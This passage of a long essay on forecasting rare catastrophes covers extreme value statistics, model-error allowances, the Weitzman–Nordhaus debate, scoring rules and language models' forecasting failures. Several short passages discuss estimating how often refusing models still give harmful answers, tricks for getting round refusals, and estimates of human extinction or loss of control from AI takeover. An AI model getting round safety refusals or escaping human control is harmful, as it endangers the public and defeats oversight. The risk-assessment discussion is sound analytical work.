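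Different simple views give Karnofsky very different starting probabilities. If humanity has between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries in total, the starting chance that this one is the most important is at most one in 1,000. He puts the chance at 15% to 30%. To get from one in 1,000 to even 15%, he would need evidence about 180 times more likely to appear if he is right than if he is wrong.

Another approach uses only how long people have tried to build human-level AI, how much effort they have put in, and their lack of success by 2021. Because they had been trying for only about 65 years, the effort in the coming decades would be large relative to the effort so far. The table compares the resulting probabilities with Karnofsky's. To justify moving from this approach's probability to his, the evidence must be more likely if transformative AI arrives by that date than if it does not, and the last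 column shows how many times more likely.

| Arrival by | Starting probability | Karnofsky's forecast | Strength of evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 8% | More than 10% | At least 1.3 times |
| 2060 | 13% | About 50% | About 7 times |
| 2100 | 20% | About 67% | About 8 times |

Evidence this strong is not unusual, and Karnofsky concludes that careful forecasts of transformative AI deserve attention even if they involve guesswork. The starting probabilities come from a report by Open Philanthropy, the foundation he then helped to run, as he discloses. The calculation covers only when AI might transform society, so a reader who accepts every figure in the table still has no basis for a probability of extinction.

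Karnofsky also considers the more general objection that people throughout history have claimed their own cause mattered more than anything else, and most of them must have been wrong. He replies that anyone who rejects all such claims would also reject a true one. This is right, but it doesn't help a government with a long list of imaginable disasters and a limited budget. Narayanan and Kapoor note that governments put little effort into preparing for alien invasions, and few people think they should do more, but a rule that gave weight to every risk without a number would have to include this one.

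A rule that counts a disaster simply because someone can imagine it could also contradict itself. Restricting AI might leave a country defenceless against a rival's AI, and not restricting it might lead to a loss of control, so the rule would support both policies.

A government therefore needs some way to choose among unquantified risks. It could ask whether anyone has observed the early steps toward a harm, and whether known causes connect those steps to it. Rapid ice flow did well on both questions in 2007, since satellites had recorded glaciers speeding up and more ice in the sea must raise its level. An alien invasion fails on both. Extinction caused by AI falls in between. Researchers have measured rapid growth in AI's abilities, but only argument supports the later steps, in which people lose control and cannot regain it. That is enough to justify further research and inexpensive precautions,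 but not to determine how much freedom or money a government should give up.

### What to look for in a forecast

A forecaster who can't give an omitted risk a probability can still list it and state which way it pushes the result. Such a list for the upper end of the 2007 sea-level range could have read as follows.

| Left out of the range | Effect on the upper end | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Ice flow speeds up as the climate warms | Raises it | 10 to 20 cm, possibly more |
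| Ice flow slows down again | Lowers it | 2 cm |
| Warming makes land and oceans absorb less carbon dioxide | Raises it | About 15 cm |
| Models gave too little sea-level rise for past decades | Probably raises it | Unknown |

The sizes come from the IPCC's report, except for the 15 centimetres, which is Rahmstorf's own rough estimate. Most of the omitted items would raise the projection, so a reader of this table would probably not have mistaken 59 centimetres for the worst case. Rahmstorf concluded that a rise of more than a metre was possible, but stressed that he was not predicting one.

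Omissions can also make a forecast too pessimistic. Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus* quotes Oppenheimer and colleagues, who point out that most models of the cost of cutting emissions left out how technology improves in response to policy. If buying more solar panels makes them cheaper, as Wright's law suggests, these models overstate the cost. Similarly, a forecast of harm from AI will be too high if it leaves out how companies and governments would react to early accidents.

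Petra could attach a list like this to her forecast of $1,000 for a fabricator in 2031. A cartel would push the price up and a cheaper motor would push it down. The untraceable weapon would hardly affect the price, so a list that covered only errors in the price forecast would leave it out. She should give the weapon a separate line and describe how much harm it could do. Chicago Booth's *To sway someone's decision, use numbers* advises stressing the magnitude of anything that lacks a number.

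## Estimating a tail from little or no data

Petra may know how much harm a printed weapon could do and still not know how likely that harm is. How she might estimate the probability depends on what data exist. If a kind of event is common but the worst cases are rare, she can extrapolate from the bad cases to the worse ones. If the event has never happened, she can use data from similar events, allow for the chance that a reassuring argument is wrong, or give a range without a probability.

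### Extrapolating from large events to larger ones

Fires are better documented than weapons as a danger of fabricators. Suppose an insurer has records of 400 fires that fabricators started. Twenty of them did more than $100,000 of damage, and none did more than $600,000. The insurer wants to know how likely a large fire is to do more than $600,000 of damage.

Fitting a curve to all 400 fires would be a mistake, because the many small ones would determine its shape. Statisticians instead choose a high threshold, here $100,000, and fit a curve only to the events above it. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, explain why this works. Under mild conditions, the amounts by which events exceed a high enough threshold approximately follow one family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution, whatever the smaller events look like. The chance that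 an event above the threshold exceeds it by more than x is

(1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale, σ, is measured in dollars here and sets the typical size of the excess. The shape, ξ, determines how quickly the probability falls. When the shape is zero, the formula becomes e^(−x/σ), so each additional σ of excess cuts the probability by the same proportion. A positive shape gives a fat tail, and a negative shape puts a maximum on damage.

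If the scale is $50,000, a fire that does $600,000 of damage is ten scale units above the $100,000 threshold. With a shape of 0, the chance that a large fire does at least that much damage is e^(−10), or about 0.00005. With a shape of 0.5, it is (1 + 5)^(−2), or about 0.03.

| Shape | Chance of exceeding the threshold by 1 scale unit | By 3 scale units | By 10 scale units |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 35% | 3% | 0 |
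| 0 | 37% | 5% | 0.005% |
| 0.25 | 41% | 11% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 16% | 3% |

The curves nearly agree where the insurer has most of its data. Among 20 large fires, it should expect seven to pass $150,000 if the shape is 0 and nine if it is 0.5, a difference that luck could easily produce. But a large fire is about 600 times as likely to pass $600,000 if the shape is 0.5 as it is if the shape is 0.

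The standard error of the estimated shape is roughly (1 + ξ) divided by the square root of the number of events above the threshold. If the insurer estimates a shape of 0.25 from its 20 large fires, the 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.8. With 100 large fires, it would still run from about 0 to 0.5, and the insurer would need to record about 2,000 fires to get 100 large ones. Someone studying floods, with only one maximum a year, would need centuries of data for a precise estimate.

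The insurer could get more data by lowering the threshold, but then ordinary kitchen fires would affect the curve. If it raises the threshold, it has too few fires to fit a curve at all. Belzile and Davison review more than 40 procedures for choosing a threshold and suggest a minimum of about 20 events above it. They also point out that analysts often ignore the uncertainty this choice adds.

Another response is to fix the shape instead of estimating it. *Assessing Extrapolation of Peaks Over Thresholds with Martingale Testing* (2025), which uses climate simulations, set the shape to zero because the extrapolation was so sensitive to it. This makes the answer stable, but it assumes that the tail is not fat. An insurer that did the same with a scale of $50,000 would get 0.005%, even if its largest fires suggested a fat tail.

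All this also assumes that future fires will resemble past ones. If manufacturers switch to a printing material that burns hotter, the old records come from a different process, and choosing another threshold won't correct the estimate.

Developers of AI systems have more data than most forecasters because they can run a system as often as they like. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, mostly researchers at Anthropic, studied whether a small test could predict failures among the far larger number of requests a system receives in use. A request that a model nearly always refuses may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. The researchers measured this chance for each request in a test set, put the results on a suitable logarithmic scale, and fitted a straight line to the ten highest. They then extended the line to estimate the highest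 chance of a harmful answer for any request in a larger set.

The researchers could check their forecasts because they had generated 100,000 requests for each dangerous substance. From tests of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time. Their method, which fitted the tail separately, gave too low a figure in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a bell-shaped curve fitted to all the requests.

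Fitting a straight line also fixes the shape at zero, but here the researchers had tested that assumption on data they held back. The method still relies on only ten points, and it assumes that the test requests are typical of those in actual use, which would no longer hold if someone found a new trick for getting round the model's refusals. The method also doesn't cover harms that a single request can't cause, such as a gradual loss of control over AI.

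### Borrowing from similar cases

When the dangerous event is missing from the record, a forecaster can look for a similar event that is in it. Sun and colleagues' experiment, which hid strong cyclones from a weather model, shows unusually clearly when this works.

The researchers removed every moment when sea-level air pressure fell below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics, which was a quarter of the data. Stronger storms have lower pressure, so this took out the strong storms. For comparison, they made a second set by removing a random quarter of the data while keeping all the strong storms. They trained five copies of the model on each set, because chance affects how each copy turns out, and tested them on 20 storms whose pressure fell below 970 hectopascals.

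The failure with Hurricane Lee was typical. Across all 20 storms, forecasts from the models trained without strong storms usually stopped at around 980 hectopascals, barely beyond the strongest tropical storm in their training data. When the researchers started a forecast from a storm already stronger than that, these models forecast that it would weaken. Yet they were as accurate as the other models on everyday weather and weaker cyclones, so the usual accuracy scores would not have revealed the problem.

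The models' training data included many examples of pressures below 988 hectopascals, from winter storms far from the tropics, but these did not help. Winter storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones draw theirs from the heat released when water vapour condenses, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two.

Cyclones in another ocean did help. Sun and colleagues trained further models on data that lacked strong storms in just one ocean, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. When tested in that ocean, these models forecast intensification every time, and for many storms the forecast pressure fell well below 970 hectopascals. They were generally less accurate than the models trained on all the data, but did about as well for 3 of the 13 storms in the western Pacific. A good comparison case therefore has the same mechanism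 as the missing event, since a similar size alone is not enough.

Later research is more encouraging about AI weather forecasting. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, tested four newer AI systems, which forecast a range of outcomes, on temperature and wind records broken in 2022. For heat and cold, they beat a leading physics-based system at almost every lead time. For heat, their advantage was greater when the old record was broken by a wider margin, partly because the physics-based system forecast too many extreme records. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, reached the same conclusion about heat and confirmed it with measurements from weather stations.

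Van Velthoven and colleagues also explain why some earlier tests made AI look worse than it was. A model that forecasts the average of the possible outcomes will seem to underestimate the extremes if researchers test it only on days they selected because the outcomes were extreme. This selection effect can't explain the result of Sun and colleagues, who tested copies of the same model on the same storms and changed only the training data.

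The newer results don't overturn that finding either. A record temperature in one place may be ordinary elsewhere, so a model can learn about it from other regions, much as it learned about Pacific storms from Atlantic ones. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment on the newer systems by removing all strong cyclones from their training data. These systems also still have trouble with intensity. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that the best AI system located about 90% of 41 storms from 2025 more accurately than the physics-based system did, but tended to underestimate their peak winds.

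For AI catastrophe, forecasters must choose comparison cases without any such test. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected dozens of candidates. One group covers what happens to other species when a much more intelligent one appears, and his weighted average for the share that die out is about 7%. Another covers threats that people have said could end humanity, such as asteroids and engineered diseases, with an average of about 0.005% over fifty years. Depending on how he combined the groups, his probability of human extinction from AI by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

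He offers these figures as starting points to adjust, and they show which comparison a high or low estimate relies on. But the weather model results suggest that the choice of comparison should depend on the mechanism. Forecasters disagree about the mechanism, and averaging the groups doesn't settle which group is relevant. Someone who thinks advanced AI would compete with people for resources will choose the species, and someone who thinks of it as a product will choose recalls of cars and medicines.

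### Allowing for the chance that the model is wrong

Sometimes a forecaster does have a calculation, and it gives a tiny probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is only the probability of disaster if the calculation is sound. The full probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

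Suppose a model puts the risk of a disaster at one in a million. The forecaster thinks there is a 0.1% chance that the model is wrong, and that the risk would then be 1%. The total is

0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.000011

This total is 11 times the model's estimate, and ten-elevenths of it comes from the possibility of error. Making the model's estimate a thousand times smaller would hardly change the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of the physicists who assessed the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, spoke of probabilities below 10^(−40). Even if an argument implies a probability that low, nobody can be that sure the argument is correct.

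The correction matters only for small probabilities. If the model's estimate of the risk had been 10%, the same allowance for error would have changed it by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

Some evidence supports the 0.1% figure. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction, so the true rate of flawed papers is probably higher. Hospital staff, who have good reason to be careful, get the dose wrong about 1% to 2% of the time. Even physicists with a well-tested theory can leave something out. In 1954 American weapon designers expected a hydrogen bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had neglected a reaction involving one form of lithium.

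The more steps an argument has, the more likely it is to contain an error. A safety assessment for an earlier collider on Long Island put the risk of one kind of disaster below two in a billion a year, in an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, over a million times the risk the assessment reported.

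These rates are also borrowed from other work, so their relevance again depends on how similar the cases are. Physicists checking whether an experiment could destroy the Earth may well be more careful than the average medical researcher. But people who want an experiment to go ahead may look less hard for reasons to stop it.

There is almost no evidence for the 1%. Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea how likely a disaster is if the safety argument fails, and a mistake in a safety argument does not make the thing itself dangerous. For example, after the Long Island collider had run for five years, two researchers noticed that its safety assessment had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody could have survived to observe the alternative. They corrected this flaw, used other evidence, and estimated a risk below one in a trillion a year, which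 was lower than the original limit.

The next table shows how much the answer depends on both judgments when the model gives one in a million.

| Risk if the model is wrong | Total with a 0.1% chance of error | Total with a 1% chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 101 times the model's figure | About 1,000 times |
| 1% | 11 times | 101 times |
| 0.01% | 1.1 times | 2 times |

One way to estimate the risk if the model is wrong is to ask how likely the disaster would seem if nobody had ever built the model. The answer should depend on whether anyone can describe how the disaster could happen. Otherwise, the formula could seem to rule out every action, even dropping a pencil, because no proof that an action is safe can be infallible. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping the pencil would be just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out.

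A second, independent argument can make a safety case much more reliable. If two arguments each have a 0.1% chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The later assessment of the Large Hadron Collider used three lines of argument about black holes, partly for this reason. But arguments from the same physicists are unlikely to be fully independent, because one mistaken belief could undermine all of them.

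Forecasts about AI use far less reliable models, so the allowance for error can affect the estimate more than the model does. When Erdil halved his 20% chance of finding a brain-like learning algorithm by 2030, he in effect assumed a 50% chance that his model was wrong and no chance of success if it was. He said the true figure should be higher than 10%, which would have meant assuming some chance of success even if the model was wrong. If he had put that chance at 10%, the total would have been 15%.

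### Giving a range without a probability

If the 1% is too arbitrary to defend, a forecaster can instead show the possible outcome beside the main forecast and admit that nobody can say how likely it is. The IPCC did this for sea level in 2021. In 2007 it had left future changes in ice flow out of its main range.

For a future with very high emissions, the IPCC's 2021 report gave a "likely" range of 0.63 to 1.01 metres of sea-level rise by 2100, where "likely" means a probability of at least two in three. The range covered only processes that scientists understood well enough to have at least medium confidence in the result. A dashed line on the graph, well above the range, showed what could happen if ice sheets broke up through processes in which confidence was low. The report said that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100, and 5 metres by 2150, "cannot be ruled out" (RealClimate, 2021).

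Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2023), in *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users*, distinguish uncertainty that scientists can express as probabilities from ambiguity, where the evidence doesn't support any single set of probabilities. They reviewed how earlier reports had presented both, and how regional planners had simplified the results for their own use. Planning documents that copy a single range tend to leave out the ambiguity. The review influenced the IPCC's 2021 report, which tried to show both.

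This is clearly better than a warning in words. A port authority that reads "2 metres" can map what would flood, and people give more weight to a risk when it has a number. The dashed line also keeps the speculative estimate out of the main range, so planners who need only the better-established projection can still use that range.

But a planner can't tell from the dashed line whether a 2-metre rise has a 10% chance or a 0.1% chance, and the right height for a sea wall may depend on the answer. Planners might treat 2 metres as the forecast and build for it, or dismiss it as something that merely can't be excluded. Some readers will also mistake the IPCC's outer figure for a maximum, as they did with its 2007 figure of 59 centimetres. The approach suits decisions that people can revise, such as building a wall for 1 metre on foundations that would support a higher one.

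It also needs something to calculate. Glaciologists could get a figure in metres from their models of how ice sheets might break up, even if they didn't trust those models. Petra could estimate how many people an attack with a printed weapon might kill by comparing it with attacks using ordinary weapons. For a loss of control over AI, a forecaster could describe outcomes from a brief disruption to extinction, a range too wide to help a government much in deciding what to prepare for.

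### When the tail dominates the calculation

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that the worst outcomes can affect a decision more than everything else combined, which would make it harmful to leave their probability blank. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he called for a new approach to the costs and benefits of climate policy. Economists call his central result the dismal theorem.

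The theorem starts from the common assumption that an extra dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. In a standard formula, the dollar's value is proportional to consumption raised to the power −η, where η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, halving a person's consumption makes an extra dollar worth four times as much to them. As consumption approaches zero, the value grows without limit.

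Suppose that the logarithm of future consumption follows a normal distribution, but economists have to estimate its spread from a limited number of observations. As with the cost trends, this turns the normal distribution into Student's t, which has a fat tail. On the logarithmic scale, the probability of a loss falls only as a power of its size, while the value of an extra dollar rises exponentially with it. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the expected value of an extra dollar in the future is infinite. With more observations, the exponential overtakes the power only at larger losses, but the expected value remains infinite for any finite number of observations.

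Taken literally, the theorem implies that people should give up almost everything they have today to protect the future. Weitzman instead took this as a sign that the model needed a limit on how bad things could get, and proposed one based on what people would pay to reduce the risk of losing civilisation. The model then gives a finite answer, but that answer depends heavily on the limit, which nobody knows how to set.

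He illustrated the danger with rough figures for climate change. If governments tightened their policies only gradually, he put the chance of more than 10°C of warming over about two centuries at 5%, and of more than 20°C at 1%. He called these estimates "wildly uncertain" and argued that the uncertainty was a reason to take them more seriously. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to their technical form. The basic idea is that what matters is how fast probabilities fall relative to how fast damage rises.

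### The conditions Nordhaus identified

William Nordhaus replied in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) that the theorem holds only under strong conditions. He says it requires that people regard zero consumption as infinitely bad, and that the tail be so fat that, as outcomes get worse, their probability falls more slowly than their harm grows.

He finds the first condition unrealistic. It implies that a society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a collision, even one in 10^(1,000,000). Real societies accept tiny risks of ruin when removing them costs too much.

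A numerical example supports him. If η is 2 and the probability falls with the tenth power of the loss on the logarithmic scale, the product of probability and value keeps shrinking until consumption is about 1/150 of today's level, which for the average person would mean living on less than $100 a year. It starts to grow only beyond that point, so the infinite result comes from levels of consumption at which nobody would be alive. The example shows that the infinity is not a fact about the world, but it doesn't show that the tail is unimportant, because with fewer observations the product starts to grow at smaller losses.

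For the second condition, Nordhaus drew on similar cases, using data on output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output per person fell by at least 15% in 11% of ten-year periods, and by more than half in about 1%. He then estimated how fast the probability of a collapse declines as collapses get deeper. In his simplified version of the theorem, the expected value of an extra dollar is infinite only if η is at least 1 plus the exponent of this decline. He took 3 as a representative exponent, which would require an η of at least 4, more aversion to risk than economists normally observe.

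But the exponent depends on which disasters he included. It was 4.2 for all declines above 15%, but 2.4, with a standard error of 0.75, for declines of more than 70%. In the insurer's terms, the shape rises from about 0.24 to 0.42 as the threshold goes up. The deepest collapses in the data all happened in one country, Liberia, so we have little evidence on whether the tail really gets fatter. A country in ruins can also get help from abroad, which the whole world could not.

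Nordhaus also disputes Weitzman's temperature estimates, which average the 95th percentiles of 22 studies and so give a study with very little data as much influence as one with a lot. Nordhaus argues from the ice-core record of the past 400,000 years that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air is very unlikely to warm the planet by more than about 12°C. A firm upper limit on warming would rule out the infinite result, provided that the economic damage at that limit is finite. Weitzman had anticipated this objection and argued that the damage from extreme warming is so uncertain that an upper limit on temperature hardly helps.

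Nordhaus adds that the theorem does not include policies. If nothing could prevent the very worst outcomes, they would be equally bad whatever a government did, so they would not affect its choice. He concludes that nobody has yet found a real case where the theorem applies, but that forecasters should keep looking for one.

His most useful suggestion for a forecaster is to repeat an analysis with rarer and rarer events included and check whether the best decision stops changing. The insurer can do this by capping the damage from each fire and calculating how much of the average excess over $100,000 the cap leaves out.

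| Shape | Share left out with a cap at 10 scale units | At 100 scale units | At 1,000 scale units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005% | Practically none | Practically none |
| 0.5 | 17% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 0.9 | 77% | 61% | 47% |

If the shape is 0, the insurer can ignore fires beyond the first cap. At 0.5, it has to include larger fires, but raising the cap further soon makes little difference to the estimate. At 0.9, fires that would each cost more than $50 million account for almost half of the expected damage. Once the shape reaches 1, the average is infinite and no cap is high enough. The insurer's 20 large fires gave an interval for the shape of −0.3 to 0.8, so its own records can't establish whether fires larger than any it has seen account for a small part of its costs or most of them.

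## Scoring forecasts and learning from the record

The insurer could learn more about its largest fires by writing down forecasts now and grading them as claims come in. To grade them, it needs a scoring rule, a formula that turns a probability forecast and an outcome into a grade. Under some popular rules, mistakes about rare events barely change the grade, so the choice of rule affects what a forecaster can learn.

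### The Brier score and rare events

The Brier score grades forecasts of events that either happen or don't. It is the squared gap between forecast and outcome,

(p − y)²

where p is the probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. One who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

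Nobody can expect to gain by reporting a probability they don't believe. If someone believes the probability is p but reports q, the score they should expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and the term before it is smallest when q equals p. Statisticians call a rule with this property proper.

Rare events are a problem for the Brier score because (q − p)² is tiny whenever both probabilities are small. Suppose Hugh gives a 1% chance that someone will kill a head of state with a printed weapon next year, and Petra gives a 0.01% chance. The table compares their Brier and logarithmic scores. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

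| | Hugh, 1% | Petra, 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score if nothing happens | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 |
| Brier score if the assassination happens | 0.9801 | 0.9998 |
| Logarithmic score if nothing happens | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Logarithmic score if the assassination happens | 4.6 | 9.2 |

If the assassination doesn't happen, the Brier scores differ by 0.0001. One ordinary question can outweigh that, since saying 61% instead of 60% for an event that happens improves the score by about 0.008. If the assassination does happen, Petra's Brier score is only 2% worse than Hugh's, although she thought it a hundred times less likely, while her logarithmic score is twice as bad as his. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, suggest logarithmic scoring for rare disasters because it penalizes such misses heavily.

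No scoring rule can make up for a lack of events, though. Even if Hugh's 1% is exactly right every year, there is a 37% chance that a century will pass without an assassination, and Petra would then have the better score under both rules.

Luck affects scores even on ordinary questions. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) models a tournament with 100 questions whose true probabilities range from 5% to 95%. A forecaster who knew every true probability would have an average total score of 16.75, but chance moves the total noticeably from one tournament to the next. A rival whose every probability is wrong by 10 percentage points would beat that forecaster about one time in nine.

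### Scoring a whole distribution

Petra's price forecast needs another rule, because a price can take any value. For any amount z, her forecast distribution gives a probability, F(z), that the price will be z or less. That is a yes-or-no forecast with a Brier score of its own. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, adds up these scores over every possible z:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

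Here y is the actual price, and 1[z ≥ y] equals 1 when z is at least y and 0 otherwise. The CRPS is in the units of the forecast, here dollars, and lower is again better. If a forecaster puts all the probability on one number, the CRPS is the size of the error. The next table gives the CRPS of three forecasts for the fabricator in 2031.

| Actual price | Exactly $1,000 | Evenly spread from $800 to $1,200 | Evenly spread from $500 to $1,500 |
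|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0 | 33 | 83 |
| $1,200 | 200 | 133 | 123 |
| $1,500 | 500 | 433 | 333 |

A narrow forecast scores better than a wide one if the price falls close to its center, but worse if the price is far off. Because the CRPS is measured in dollars, it also penalizes an overestimate more than an underestimate by the same factor. If the actual price is $1,000, a forecast ten times too high is off by $9,000, while one ten times too low is off by only $900. A forecaster who cares about ratios can score the logarithm of the price instead.

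### Whether a good score means safety

Philip Tetlock and the former trader Nassim Taleb have argued for over a decade about how useful yes-or-no scores are to people who face large losses. They began in agreement, warning in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (Taleb and Tetlock, 2013) that real exposures usually vary in size and that yes-or-no bets capture them poorly.

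Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, illustrates this with a trader who expects the market to rise but bets that it will fall. Suppose there is a 70% chance of a 1% rise and a 30% chance of a 10% fall. A forecaster asked only whether the market will rise should say yes, but someone who owns the market would lose 2.3% on average.

The same mistake is easy to make with disasters. A forecaster might multiply the chance that a loss passes some threshold by the size of the threshold and call the result the expected loss. That is nearly right for a thin tail, where losses beyond a high threshold are seldom much larger than the threshold itself. In a fat tail, the chance of a loss greater than x falls in proportion to x^(−α), and the true figure is larger by a factor of

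α / (α − 1)

The exponent α is 1 divided by the shape in the insurer's formula. If the shape is 0.5, α is 2 and the expected loss is twice the naive figure. If α is 1.15, as in one of Taleb's examples, the expected loss is almost eight times the naive figure. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the chance of a fire above $10 million and earn identical Brier scores, yet expect very different losses from such fires.

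In 2022 Taleb and two co-authors called research on superforecasters a "masquerade" that claimed to assess tail risks with contests resembling sport. Tetlock and colleagues replied that assessing tails had never been the goal. A research agency of the US intelligence community had funded the tournaments to improve analysts' answers to questions that would resolve soon. The organisers chose events that seemed 10% to 90% likely. On more than 400 such questions, the winning programme's Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its competitors. Tetlock and colleagues concede that nobody has tested the programme's methods on tail risks, and that there are good statistical reasons to expect the benefit to shrink towards zero as events get rarer.

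But they also argue that choosing which disasters to prepare for requires some judgment of how likely each one is. Better forecasting reduces false alarms but still leaves many. They roughly estimate that superforecasters who flagged 99% of real threats would also flag 90% of harmless ones, compared with 96% for ordinary forecasters.

Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, answered that a small error in the probability of an event can correspond to an unlimited error in its size. In a fat tail with exponent α, the size that events exceed with probability p is proportional to p^(−1/α). If α is 0.5, lowering the probability from 2% to 1% quadruples that size. They put α well below 1 for pandemics and wars, which would make the average death toll infinite if the world's population did not limit it. They also asked what practical difference it makes to refine the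 chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17%.

Taleb and colleagues are right that an insurer can learn almost nothing about its largest fires from good Brier scores on ordinary questions. Their doubts about the value of probabilities are less convincing, because anyone who spends money preparing for pandemics instead of printed weapons has compared the two risks, even if they used no numbers. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a president would have done in 2019 if early warnings had raised the chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. Both sides agree that work on tail risks needs forecasts of the whole distribution. Such forecasts can also reveal errors on less extreme questions that scores on yes-or-no forecasts miss.

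### More capable models, worse forecasts

In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) graded the same forecasts with both kinds of score and reached opposite conclusions about which language models forecast best. They ranked up to 30 models by general capability, using an index of many benchmarks. Each model gave the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of its forecast. The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between capability and accuracy, which is +1 if more capable models are always more accurate and −1 if they are always less accurate.

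The first test used Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations build cities and fight wars. AI players played many games, and the researchers paused each one partway through. They gave the language models a report on the state of the game and asked them to forecast quantities such as a civilisation's treasury and population at several later turns. The games were new, so no model could have seen the outcomes in training.

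For the second test, the researchers simulated 50 epidemics in which cases grew exponentially until a public-health measure reduced transmission. They gave the models 60 days of the rising phase as unlabelled numbers and asked for forecasts up to 210 days ahead. As a control, they made series that grew in a straight line and then had the same kind of sudden drop.

The third test used real measles cases in the United States from 1928 to 1962, before there was a vaccine. It covered 1,339 outbreaks, each in one state and one season. The models received the first 12 weeks of data from each outbreak.

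| Data | Correlation at a short horizon | Correlation at a long horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated game | +0.67 | −0.42 |
| Simulated epidemics | Negative | −0.62 |
| Straight-line growth with a drop | No figure given | +0.61 |
| Measles | +0.64 (2 weeks) | −0.41 (20 weeks) |

More capable models were better at forecasting the game and measles a short way ahead and worse further out. A sudden drop alone doesn't cause this failure, since in the control more capable models forecast the straight-line series better even when the drop was permanent. The failure occurred when growth got steeper and then broke, because the more capable models recognised the pattern and extended it further. Errors in extending an exponential curve also grow much faster than errors in extending a straight line.

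The percentiles support this explanation. In the game, the correlation for the 90th percentile fell from +0.78 to −0.57 as the horizon lengthened, while the correlation for the 10th percentile hardly changed. The more capable models raised the top of their range to follow the growth and left the bottom where it was. This happened with the treasury and three other quantities that often fell during a game. More capable models were still somewhat better at the longest horizon for the number of technologies, which can't fall, and for an overall score that rarely fell.

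A separate experiment compared two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, each before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Both the larger size and the extra training made long-range epidemic forecasts worse. The training increased the error more than tenfold for 41% of the epidemics with the smaller model and 63% with the larger one. It did not increase the error that much for any of the straight-line series.

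Merrill and colleagues found the same pattern in COVID-19 cases, American house prices before the crash, and 12 episodes of hyperinflation. They chose these examples because their growth was known to have ended, so the examples can't show how often the problem occurs. The measles data are better evidence because the researchers used every outbreak with adequate records. Influenza, which grows less explosively, showed no such reversal.

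Telling the models what the numbers represented helped in some cases. It reversed the correlation for COVID-19 but made no difference for hyperinflation, although models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers when asked about the episodes. One forecast for Brazil by Claude Opus 4.6 included the possibility that a currency reform might stabilise prices but still followed the trend, and its median was about seven million times too high.

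### How yes-or-no scoring hid the failure

When the researchers asked yes-or-no questions about the same games, more capable models did better, with a correlation of +0.45. To rule out an effect of the question format, they also converted the percentile forecasts into probabilities that a quantity would exceed its median outcome. For the four quantities that often fell, more capable models did better when these probabilities were judged by Brier score (+0.50), but worse when the same forecasts were judged by CRPS (−0.51). For measles, more capable models had better Brier scores at all nine thresholds tested.

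Suppose, for example, that an outbreak reaches 1,000 cases, and the yes-or-no question was whether there would be more than 500. One model gives this a 90% probability and has a 90th percentile of 3,000 cases. Another gives it 95% and has a 90th percentile of 3 million. The second model has the better Brier score, 0.0025 against 0.01, because the score doesn't depend on how far above 500 its forecast went. The CRPS includes the thresholds between 3,000 and 3 million, where the second model scores much worse.

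These results strongly support grading whole distributions, but they don't establish which model a hospital should use. The measles scores measured error in number of cases, so they penalized forecasts that were ten times too high much more than forecasts that were ten times too low. A hospital that fears running out of beds might prefer to penalize low forecasts more, although a forecast seven million times too high would be useless to any hospital.

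The sample of models is also small, and many come from the same companies. Without Mistral's three models, the measles correlation at 16 weeks weakens from −0.40 to −0.20. However, keeping only the most capable model from each release family makes the reversal stronger in both the game and the measles data. The newest model tested dates from early 2026, so current models may do better or worse.

### The record on AI progress

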